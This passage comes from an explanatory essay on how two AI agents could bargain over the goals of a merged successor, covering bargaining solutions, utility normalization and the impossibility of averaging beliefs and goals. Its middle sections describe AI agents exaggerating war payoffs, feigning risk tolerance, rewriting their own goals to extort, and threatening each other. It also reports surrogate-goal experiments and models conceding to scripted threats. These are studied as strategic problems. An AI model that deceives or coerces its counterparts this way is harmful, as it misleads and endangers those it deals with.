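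Peitler and Schlag use another economist's example of five kindergarten children to show what can go wrong with a narrow range. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two options count, one extra toy spans the whole range of a healthy child's utility, and the first option wins by 4 to 1. If the range also includes outcomes in which one of the healthy children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing and the second option wins.

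The table compares the rules on the war example.

| Rule | A's units, linear utilities | A's units, square-root utilities | A's weight, square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 58 | 59.2 | 0.547 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 58 | 59.0 | 0.545 |
| Egalitarian (equal gains in utility) | 58 | 62.5 | 0.564 |
| Range over all divisions | any division | 50.0 | 0.500 |
| Range over divisions both prefer to war | 48 to 68 | 60.0 | 0.550 |

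Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends the rule in the last row because, unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, it suits an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility. For a single indivisible item, those two solutions prescribe a coin toss but rule out both of its results, which is the conflict Diamond pointed out. Peitler thinks the coin toss appeals to people for other reasons: it treats them visibly alike, is the obvious way to break a tie, and restrains a biased arbitrator. He also cites the American Arbitration Association's claim that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 percent of cases.

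This is a reasonable defense for an arbitrator, but it does little for A and B. With linear utilities, every division from 48 to 68 units maximizes the rescaled sum, including the one that leaves B no better off than war, so the rule doesn't settle what they are bargaining over. Peitler also describes a version with unequal weights to reflect bargaining power, but those weights have to come from outside the rule.

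Range depends only on the best and worst outcomes. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer to equalize the variance, which measures how widely a party's utilities are spread over all the options. They developed the method mainly for weighing moral theories, and argue that it is the best way to give everyone an equal say.

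Variance depends on how the options are listed. Suppose A and B have three plans, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The variances are equal, so the first two plans tie. If the first plan is listed twice, with some trivial difference such as the color of the ink, A's utilities become 1, 1, 0, 0 and B's become 0, 0, 1, 0. B's utilities now have the smaller variance, so B's weight rises to about 0.54 and its favorite plan wins. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls this sensitivity a serious drawback and finds that range, though crude, has better formal properties.

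A commenter on that essay suggested setting the weights so that one more dollar is worth the same to each party, then noticed a flaw. A party with diminishing returns values an extra dollar more as it gets poorer, so the rule shrinks its weight. That makes it poorer still, and the cycle repeats until it has nothing.

Whatever statistic the parties choose, they should fix the weights once for the whole range of decisions the successor may face. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that recalculating them for each decision can produce a cycle, in which option A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When a decision has only two options, rescaling makes the gap between them equally large for every party, so the decision becomes a majority vote. With three or more parties, majority votes can produce such cycles.

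### Should the stronger party get more?

Under the Nash solution, a party with more military strength gets a larger share. If A wins a war with probability p and utilities are linear, A gets 80p + 10 units, which is 58 at p = 0.6 and 82 at p = 0.9. The solution splits equally only the 20 units that war would destroy, and divides the other 80 according to each side's chance of winning. This gives each side a reason to arm before the talks begin.

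In Nash's model, neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so if negotiation fails, Bill and Jack keep the objects they already own. An equal division of gains is much easier to call fair from that starting point than from one based on what each side could take by force.

Ignoring strength altogether is also a problem, because the stronger party may refuse to sign. With square-root utilities and ranges taken over all divisions, A gets 50 units whatever its chance p of winning a war. A accepts this at p = 0.6 but prefers to fight once p exceeds about 0.79. B would then have no way to enforce the equal division, even though it might consider it fair.

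Recent work on AI agents mostly adopts the standard solutions without reopening this question. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) deals with AI systems that propose how to divide gains in settings such as supply contracts and legal disputes. It uses the Nash solution as the benchmark and criticizes existing methods for producing proposals well below the Pareto frontier. Since correcting a biased proposal afterward isn't enough, it steers a generative model toward the Nash solution while the model is producing the proposal. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares four rules for choosing a joint plan (Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and a plain sum of utilities) and notes that different rules may lead to different plans. Both papers use bargaining solutions to choose a division or a plan, not to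 set the goals of a new agent.

### Oesterheld's compromise utility function

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld makes the most developed case for impartial weights, but for a setting without war. The agents live in distant parts of a very large universe and can't communicate with or influence each other. If they reason in similar ways, each can treat its own decision to help the others as evidence that they are deciding to help too. He argues that they should therefore all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utilities, which he calls a compromise utility function.

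Oesterheld's main argument is that agents who favor their own goals miss gains from trade. Suppose A and B each choose once between taking 1 point and giving the other 1.4 points. If each gives its own utility a weight of 0.6 and the other's a weight of 0.4, both take the point, since 0.6 × 1 is more than 0.4 × 1.4, and each ends up with 1. If both use equal weights, both give, and each ends up with 1.4. Oesterheld is moderately confident that every compromise biased in this way wastes something, though he has no formal proof.

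This shows that A and B should use the same weights, but not that those weights should be impartial. If both give A's utility a weight of 0.6, A keeps its point and B gives, so A gets 2.4 and B gets nothing. That outcome is also Pareto-optimal, so B would reject it because it is a bad deal for B, not because it wastes anything. A merger produces one successor with one set of weights, so it avoids the waste automatically, but A and B still have to bargain over what those weights are.

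Oesterheld rejects the simple definitions of "impartial." Adding raw utilities makes the result depend on arbitrary scales. Rescaling all utility functions to the same range before adding them can leave a party worse off than no deal. For example, a millionaire would have to devote half of her resources to a beggar's goals. Rescaling also disadvantages an agent that cares mostly about one rarely attainable outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, that agent values nearly everything else at close to 0, so the compromise serves it only when its favorite outcome is within reach.

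He proposes instead to choose weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. This is close to the egalitarian solution and also needs a common scale, but he argues that a mistaken scale does less harm here because everyone still gains something, even if the gains are unequal. He admits that the proposal doesn't specify whether to measure an agent's gain against no cooperation at all or against cooperation among everyone else.

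Suitable weights also may not exist. In one of his examples, three agents own strawberry and vanilla cake and know how much each of them has. Unless there are ties, any fixed weights give all the strawberry cake to one agent and all the vanilla cake to one agent, so at least one of the three gets nothing. A and B have the same problem on their flat frontier, where they can use a lottery.

The proposal also takes some account of power. Oesterheld suggests that gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes, since supporters of a widely held value system would otherwise have less reason to join. The side with more resources would then get more, as it often does under the Nash solution, but the two rules measure resources differently. An agent with formidable weapons and few other resources would do well in a Nash bargain over avoiding war, but poorly under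 a rule that counts only what it contributes to the merger.

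## Threats and false claims before the merger

The bargaining rules take the parties' utilities and war payoffs as fixed and known. In practice A and B have to tell each other these numbers, and each can gain by lying. They can also change the true numbers before the talks begin, by rewriting their own goals or by preparing to hurt the other side.

### False reports

In the war example with linear utilities, war is worth 48 units to A and 32 to B, and the Nash solution gives A 58 of the 100 units. If B can't check what A would lose in a war, A can falsely claim to have a hidden shelter that raises its war payoff to 56. The claimed payoffs then add up to 88, which leaves 12 units to split equally, so A gets 56 + 6 = 62. A gains one unit for every two it exaggerates, and B can exaggerate in the same way.

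| A claims war is worth | B claims war is worth | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (true) | 32 (true) | 58 | 42 |
| 56 | 32 (true) | 62 | 38 |
| 56 | 40 | 58 | 42 |
| 60 | 44 | war, worth 48 | war, worth 32 |

If both exaggerate by 8 units, the lies cancel out. If both exaggerate by 12, their claims add up to 104 and no division satisfies both. Unless one backs down, they fight a war neither wanted. A gains even more by lying about the odds, because this raises its apparent payoff and lowers B's at the same time. If A convinces B that A's chance of winning is 0.7 instead of 0.6, A gets 66 units.

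A party can also get more under the Nash solution by misreporting its utility function to seem less risk-averse. Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that when everyone knows how the agents rank riskless outcomes, each does best to report the least risk-averse utility function that fits its ranking, whatever the other reports. Suppose A and B both have square-root utilities, and neither can pass itself off as enjoying risk. If both are honest, A gets about 59 units. If only A claims to have a linear utility, it gets about 69.5, and if only B does, A gets about 47. So both lie, and A gets 58, almost the same as with honest reports. With several goods and hidden preferences, lying can do more damage because the outcome may not be Pareto-optimal under the true utilities.

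In a merger, this kind of lie has a drawback for A, because the successor goes on to maximize the function that A reported. If A reported a linear utility, the successor will stake A's 69.5 units on a coin toss for 140 or nothing, a gamble that A actually values the same as 35 certain units. A lie about war payoffs does not have this drawback, because the successor does not use those payoffs once the parties have set the weights.

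### What private information costs

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no negotiating procedure can fully solve the problem of dishonesty, even for a simple kind of trade. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows the object's value to itself but has only a probability distribution for its value to the other, and either can refuse to take part. If the two ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure leads to a sale in exactly those cases where the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy.

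The proof covers every procedure because the parties could achieve any result of haggling by reporting honestly to a mediator who haggles for them. To make honesty worthwhile, the mediator must leave each party at least as much as it could gain by lying, but those rewards add up to more than the trade produces.

If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the outsider has to contribute at least 1/6, which is as much as the trade is worth on average. Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In one such procedure, both parties name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.4 then asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal that would have helped both. Traders miss about 44 percent of worthwhile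 sales, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16 percent of the possible gains.

The theorem assumes that utility is linear in money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the parties' utilities too strongly. The theorem also doesn't apply if a deal is certain to be worthwhile. For example, if A's war payoff can't be above 54 and B's can't be above 38, a fixed division of 58 for A and 42 for B is better than war for both, whatever they claim. Nor does the model cover hidden weapons, because A's secret would then change B's war payoff as well as its own. The theorem is still a good reason to doubt that talking alone will make A and B honest, but given these limits it doesn't prove that they will sometimes fight.

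The agents might do better to verify each other's claims. A participant in the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, an online essay about AI cooperation, describes a way to do this. Suppose A has a secret weapon that would lose its value if B knew about it. B first promises A a larger share if an agreed check confirms that the weapon exists, and makes the promise binding, perhaps by building it into a successor while A watches. A can then reveal the weapon safely. This is compatible with the theorem, which assumes that the parties can only state their values, not prove them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* gives the idea some formal support by identifying conditions under which agents that can make such promises and disclosures reach efficient outcomes.

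Another participant doubted that this removes private information, which the political scientist James Fearon gives as one of the main reasons rational states go to war. If A and B know so little about each other that they would rather fight than bargain, they might also rather fight than agree to a check. This participant suspected that a full model of the game would still show some chance of war, but nobody in the discussion built such a model. Others pointed out that A reveals something just by announcing that it has a secret, and that the secret might be a way to break promises. The last point is the most serious, because the scheme relies on promises being kept.

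### Rewriting one's own goals

An agent normally has reason to protect its goals, since a paperclip maximizer that starts to want thumbtacks will make fewer paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI may still change its goals if it cares how others treat it, they can at least partly observe the change, and it expects the change to serve its old goals. For example, an AI might threaten to punish Alice unless she cooperates. If she refuses, punishing her would only use up the AI's resources, so she has no reason to believe the threat. She would have reason to believe it if the AI visibly gave itself a strong aversion to breaking its word.

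A could exploit B by rewriting itself to prefer war to any settlement that gives it less than 65 units. B would then do best to accept the remaining 35, since war is worth only 32 to it, and A would end up 7 units above the Nash split. Inspecting A's code would not help B, because A is telling the truth about its new goals. B would have to insist on bargaining over A's original goals, which it may have no way to discover.

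If B has also rewritten itself, for example to refuse anything below 50, the two go to war. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026), a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a similar case in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. They could promise to back down if their demands turn out to be incompatible, but each might fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

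This can happen even when neither agent is greedy. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet years later they are locked into all-out war. With square-root utilities, the two solutions differ by about 0.27 units for A and B, so the two could destroy 20 units fighting over that difference.

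### Threats

A can also improve its position by making war worse for B. Suppose A spends 2 units on a weapon that, if war comes, would cost B another 16 units and A another 4. War is now worth 44 to A and 16 to B, and 98 units are left to divide. Under the Nash solution, A gets 63 and B gets 35. The weapon's only use is to threaten B, yet it earns A 5 units. If B builds the same weapon, war would leave them a total of 40 units instead of 80, and the Nash solution gives A 56 and B 40, less than the 58 and 42 they would get if neither built it.

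This is extortion rather than ordinary bargaining, because A threatens something it would otherwise have no interest in doing. B could commit to never giving in, but if A has already committed to carrying out the threat, both suffer the damage.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal makes threats less harmful without making them less effective. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking it unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. Alice has to believe that the agent really minds. She also needs a reason to choose the harmless threat, so the Center on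 Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent mind the burning slightly more than the advertisements.

B could likewise learn to mind a harmless explosion in empty space as much as the damage from A's weapon. It would still get only 35 units, because A's threat would be as effective as before. B should leave this surrogate goal out of the utility function it submits for the merger, or the successor will waste resources preventing harmless explosions.

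Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off whatever strategies they started with. Another is to bargain as before but settle any breakdown with a simulated war. If A and B accept the simulation's result, the winner gets all 100 units instead of 80, and a breakdown is worth 60 to A and 40 to B instead of 48 and 32. They have to agree on the simulation but not on what is fair.

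Agents can also lie about what they expect each other to do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each player in the game of Chicken may claim to expect the other to swerve, whatever it really believes. Their solution is a token game. The players first commit to a real action, and sometimes a payment, for every combination of symbolic moves, and then choose their moves. In the paper's version of Chicken, each player loses 9 points in a collision in the original game and 2 in the token game. Every other outcome is at least as good for both players, and the strategic structure is unchanged, so they should make the same choices and end up better off. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that need only commitments others can verify afterward.

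However, the parties may demand more if a breakdown in negotiations would do less harm. B might therefore agree to a simulated war only if A makes the same demands it would have made without one. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk that is close to a merger, two agents negotiate over a successor's values and demand 50 and 80 percent. Under their original plans, one of them triggers a doomsday device. With a safe Pareto improvement, they make the same demands and both attempt a takeover without the device. They still fight, but both are better off than under their original plans.

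### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or else it will spread damaging rumors. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model succeeds if it gives in to the surrogate threat as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one. The researchers compared four methods:

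- a prompt that explains surrogate goals;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired responses;
- three separate prompts, which have the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation;
- the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to translate.

The steps are separate because a model that has information showing a threat is harmless may be less likely to give in, which would defeat the purpose.

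Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested whether the models would start protecting money for its own sake, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behavior by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 if it didn't.

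These models are several generations old. GPT-3.5, the only one the researchers fine-tuned, refused to translate so often that its three-step results cover just 55 scenarios. The lack of a live opponent is a bigger limitation. The experiments show that developers can train or prompt a model to treat a harmless threat like a real one, but they don't show that a threatener would believe the model does this and switch to the harmless threat.

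*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer models on teamwork, including negotiation under pressure. In the negotiation tasks, a model divides resources with a teammate and is told to seek the highest combined score. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split in 100 percent of runs when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, and in 84 percent with an ordinary teammate. With a scripted teammate that pressed them, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave, they met all the criteria for success in 14 percent of runs. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99 percent of these runs, then accepted its weaker offer in 81 percent. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points, but settled for 37 when the teammate threatened to walk away.

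The drop to 14 percent makes the outcome look worse than it was, because the criteria cover how a model responds to pressure as well as the deal it reaches. Under pressure, the leading models reached the best joint result in 22 percent of runs, and the deals they made by conceding kept 95 percent of the available points on average. Conceding was often a sensible way to follow the instructions. Across 18 models, it led to a valid agreement in 97 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent when a model held firm without fully succeeding.

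A and B would each bargain for their own goals, but the combined score doesn't show how much each one gets. In the war example, every peaceful division keeps 100 percent of the joint points, however lopsided. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well an AI would defend its own share, and none of whether it would make threats itself, because the threats were scripted. But it shows that a threat to leave works on today's leading models, so anyone who negotiates with them has a reason to make one.

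## Why beliefs and goals cannot be averaged separately

So far A and B have agreed on the odds of everything, including the war, but two AIs with different training or histories may disagree. In a parenthesis at the end of his 2008 message, Dai wrote that the merged AI should then use a linear combination of the two priors and a linear combination of the two utility functions. If A and B count equally, the merged AI averages their probabilities, averages their utilities, and uses the results to make decisions. This can make it refuse things that both A and B want.

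### A project that both parties want

Suppose the world is in one of two states, and A gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.1. A project would raise A's utility by 1 and lower B's by 1 in state 1, and do the reverse in state 2. It would also lower each agent's utility by 0.1 in either state.

| | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Probability of state 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
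| A | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Successor with equal weights | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

A and B each expect to gain 0.7 from the project, so both want it. The successor refuses it because the average of their utilities is −0.1 in both states. It would refuse whatever probabilities it assigned to those states, not only the averaged 0.5.

Unequal weights don't solve the problem. If A's weight is above about 0.68 in both averages, the successor accepts this project but refuses others that both agents favor. Suppose A's weight is 0.7, which gives the successor a probability of 0.66 for state 1. Under a new deal, A gains 1 unit in state 1 and loses 4 units in state 2, while B gains 0.01 units in either state. Both agents favor the deal, since A expects to gain 0.5 units and B gains for certain, but the successor values it at about −0.49 and turns it down.

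Averaging beliefs and goals separately causes trouble only when the parties differ in both, as two AIs with separate origins probably would. If they share their beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies. If they share their goals, a successor with an averaged prior values each option at the average of what A and B expect from it, so the successor never overrules them when they agree.

### The impossibility theorems

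A more sophisticated way of combining beliefs would not help. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that meet four conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
- The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
- If all members agree in their beliefs, the group adopts those beliefs.
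- The group's choices are always Pareto-optimal, judged by each member's own beliefs and utilities.

They proved that such a group must take its beliefs from a single member. This rules out every formula for blending probabilities, however elaborate.

Tailoring the successor's beliefs to the parties' goals would violate the first condition, and Mongin (1995) shows in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that it would not solve the problem. He takes one particular set of individuals and requires only that the group, like each of them, satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that satisfies these axioms maximizes expected utility with some probabilities and some utility function. If the group must also prefer whatever all its members strictly prefer, then, under some technical conditions, it has to copy one of them. If it must satisfy Strong Pareto, no solution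 exists.

The technical conditions are mild when there are only two parties. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, which uses a closely related framework, requires only that their probabilities differ and that neither utility function is a rescaled version of the other, even with its sign reversed. The successor must then adopt both the beliefs and the goals of one party.

Bets that matter to only one party show why beliefs and goals can't be averaged separately. A, which gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, will accept any bet on state 1 in which it could lose less than nine times what it could win. If B also gains slightly from the bet, both parties want it, so the successor has to accept it too. As long as A's utility has some weight, the successor can accept all these bets only if its own probability for state 1 is at least 0.9. Bets against state 1 show in the same way that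 it can't be higher than 0.9. But the same reasoning applied to B's bets requires a probability of exactly 0.1, so the successor must give one party no weight. That violates strong Pareto, because the successor then has no reason to choose an option that benefits that party and leaves the other no worse off.

### Agents with ranges of belief

An AI might consider a range of probabilities plausible for an event, instead of a single one, and prefer one option to another only if it is better at every point in the range. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) shows that a group of such agents can respect unanimity and give every member some weight only if all their ranges share at least one point. If A's range for state 1 runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and B's from 0.1 to 0.6, the successor can use the overlap between 0.5 and 0.6. The conflict over the project also disappears, because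 each party would expect to lose 0.1 at a probability of 0.5, so neither prefers the project at every point in its range.

This looks like a generous escape, since cautious agents often have overlapping ranges. However, it depends on treating all beliefs in the range as equally plausible. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets plausibility vary by degrees. An agent in his model considers option f at least as good as option g if

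$$E_p[u(f)] + c(p) \ge E_p[u(g)]$$

for every probability distribution p. E_p stands for the expected value calculated with p, and c(p) is zero for the beliefs the agent finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. A far-fetched belief can therefore block a choice only if the choice would turn out very badly under it.

Nakamura assumes that for each party there are two outcomes that only that party ranks differently. He proves that the successor's utility must again be a weighted sum, and that its own function c must satisfy

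$$c_0(p) \ge \max(w_A c_A(p),\; w_B c_B(p))$$

for every p. The successor must have at least one most plausible belief, where c₀ is zero. If both weights are positive, c_A and c_B must also be zero there, so A and B need a most plausible belief in common. If A finds 0.60 most plausible for state 1 and B finds 0.61 most plausible, one of them gets no weight, even if both consider everything from 0.3 to 0.9 reasonably plausible.

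The result is less strange if we consider small bets. When little is at stake, the loss an agent would expect under even a slightly implausible belief is too small to block a choice. Each agent then acts almost as if its most plausible belief were its only one, and the original conflict returns.

The theorem doesn't measure how much the parties lose, though. Suppose A and B each assign an exact probability to an event and bet on it for a pot of one unit, at odds halfway between their probabilities. Each expects to gain 0.005 units if their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.61, but 0.4 units if they are 0.9 and 0.1. Two AIs that nearly agree could tolerate a successor that misses these small gains, even though it would violate unanimity.

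### Does this kind of agreement deserve respect?

A and B want the project for opposite reasons. A thinks state 1 is likely and would profit if it occurs, while B thinks state 2 is likely and would profit in that case. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that it should not count.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rapidly modernizing neighbor. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a backward way of life. The others cherish that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing important. An international organization is willing to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees, and everyone does. Mongin argues that their agreement does not justify building it. An outside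 observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and people's preference for it is not enough. The observer therefore has to look at the reasons behind the preference, and these contradict each other.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each must be more than 83 percent sure of winning, and they can't both be right. People can also agree on a voting rule because of conflicting beliefs. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote to require a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. A and B might likewise agree to let some future event decide whose goals the successor serves, each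 confident that the outcome will favor it.

Unlike the project, an ordinary trade can benefit both sides without either being wrong about anything. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* describes Alice, to whom an apple is worth two bananas, and Bob, to whom a banana is worth two apples. Each starts with one of each fruit, and both are better off if they swap so that Alice has both apples and Bob has both bananas. A successor that gives their utilities equal weight, on suitable scales, would make this swap. It refuses the project because the project is a bet that loses A and B a combined 0.2 whatever happens. Each expects to gain 0.7 but expects the other to lose 0.9.

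Mongin's argument is hard to apply to a merger because A and B make the decision themselves, rather than an outside observer, and they judge the successor by their own beliefs. If they could carry out the project under a contract, merging into a successor that refuses it would leave each of them 0.7 units worse off by its own estimate. They might still merge if they gained enough elsewhere, for instance by avoiding a war that would leave each of them 10 units worse off. But both would prefer a successor that avoids the war and also carries out the project. A philosopher may find their reasons for this preference inconsistent, but that seems to give them no reason to accept a deal they both consider worse.

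Mongin's distinctions are compatible with this reply. He separates what an observer should prefer from the principle that people may decide for themselves, and he accepts that a unanimous vote can make a choice legitimate even when the voters' preferences conflict. Gilboa and his coauthors likewise argue only that society shouldn't cite the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. A government that had to approve a merger would be in the observer's position, so the argument is strong in that case.

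Mongin also applies the objection to cases without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everybody knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists do the opposite, so both groups support the bridge. Mongin thinks the observer should disregard this agreement too. That goes too far for a theory of bargaining, because most settlements have this form. When A and B divide 100 units in peace, each accepts the other's share only to get its own.

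### Private evidence and different priors

A better reason for suspicion is that A knows that B, a capable reasoner, gives state 1 a probability of only 0.1. Mongin cites a proof by the game theorist Robert Aumann that if two agents have the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. So if A and B still disagree after telling each other everything relevant, they must have started from different priors. If they disagree only because they have different evidence, they should share it before they bet.

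Averaging can go badly wrong when evidence is private, as Mongin shows with an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. They then state the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Somebody who has drawn a white ball will say 0.1, since the number is even only if the other person has drawn one too. If both say 0.1, both have drawn white balls and the number is certainly even, but the average of their probabilities is still 0.1.

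A merger can avoid this mistake because A and B give the successor all their information as well as their resources. The successor can then draw its conclusions from all the evidence, instead of averaging two conclusions that were each based on part of it. But sharing information doesn't remove differences between the priors with which A and B interpret the evidence. Nobody knows how large such differences would be between advanced AIs.

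### Weaker unanimity conditions

Peitler and Schlag divide the ways around the impossibility into those that weaken the requirement that the group be rational and those that weaken the Pareto condition.

Gilboa and his coauthors take the second way. They require the group to follow its members only when the options are lotteries, meaning that all members agree on the probability of every event that affects the result. The group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. This is the formula in Dai's footnote. A and B can average their beliefs and goals separately if they no longer require the successor to honor agreements that rest on different beliefs.

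Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also constrains what the successor believes when A and B disagree. The proof starts from an event to which A and B both give a probability of one half. Both are indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't, so the successor must be indifferent too, which means it also gives the event a probability of one half. Extending this step shows that the successor's probability for any event is a linear function of A's and B's probabilities for that event. The theorem doesn't fix the coefficients, which may differ between beliefs and utilities, and ruling out negative ones requires further conditions.

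Even this modest condition can be too strong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the condition can commit the group to a preference that every member would abandon if they pooled their private information, much as in the urn example. The paper adds that a planner who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool the information.

Danan and his coauthors use a different restriction. Under their common-taste condition, the group must follow its members' agreement only when they rank all the outcomes at stake the same way, so they can disagree only about probabilities. The group's utility is again a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Its beliefs form a range, and every belief in that range must be a weighted average of its members' beliefs.

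This spares the group from choosing a single prior but may leave it unable to decide. One version, which *Robust Social Planning* (2025) traces to Markus Brunnermeier and his coauthors, prefers one policy to another only if it is better under every mixture of the members' beliefs. The project fails this test because its combined value is negative under every mixture. But another project might give A and B 1 unit each in state 1 and take 1 unit from each in state 2. Its value to each ranges from 0.8 under A's belief to −0.8 under B's, so the successor can't rank it against doing nothing. A and B would have to agree in advance on what the successor should do in such cases.

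Danan's condition also lets the group ignore some of its members' beliefs, which Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider a defect. In one of their examples, two politicians, Ann and Bob, would each gain 30 points from a reform in a good state and lose 70 in a bad one, so the reform is worthwhile only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Danan's condition allows the group to adopt 0.8 as its only belief and carry out the reform, although Ann is unsure about it and Bob is sure it is a mistake.

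Kurata and Nakamura therefore add a second condition. If no member considers one option at least as good as another, the group must not consider it so either. Unless this condition is restricted to common tastes, it brings spurious unanimity back even when beliefs are identical. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the range 0.2 to 0.8, and the reform gives Ann a gain of 30 in the first state and a loss of 70 in the second, while for Bob it is the reverse. For each of them, the reform has a positive expected utility under some belief in the range, so neither ranks the status quo at least as high. The condition then forbids the group to rank it at least as high, even though the average of their utilities from the reform is −20 under every belief. With the restriction, the condition is more reasonable. For every pairing of one of Ann's beliefs with one of Bob's, the group must keep some weighted average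 of the two. The group can no longer discard inconvenient beliefs, but it is undecided more often.

The same problem can arise with goals. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), the agents all agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own utility functions. The second condition then requires the group to keep a weighted sum for every combination of the members' candidate utility functions. An AI whose training left its goals vague would pass that vagueness on to the successor.

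Common-taste conditions don't avoid the impossibility in Nakamura's theorem. In his model, the function c that measures plausibility depends on the scale of the agent's utility function, so beliefs can't be fully separated from goals even when tastes agree. Fixing the scale with a particular pair of outcomes would make the group's beliefs depend on the choice of pair. Nakamura leaves open whether any reasonable weakening of the theorem's conditions would avoid the impossibility.

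Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, drops the Pareto condition and starts instead from individual liberty, requiring society to defer to a person whenever only that person's own outcome is at stake. When everyone agrees on the probabilities, society's utility must then be a weighted sum of what people want for themselves, and their wishes about others can affect only the weights. Mori extends this to people with different beliefs and again gets separate combinations of utilities and probabilities, but has to modify the deference condition to do so. If society always deferred to A about A's own bets, it would have to use A's probabilities, and deferring to B in the same way would require using B's.

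Mori's approach suits citizens better than AIs with goals for the whole world. A paperclip maximizer has no private sphere, because it cares about all matter that could become paperclips, including whatever B turns into thumbtacks. Discounting its wishes about B's share would leave out much of what it wants from the merger.

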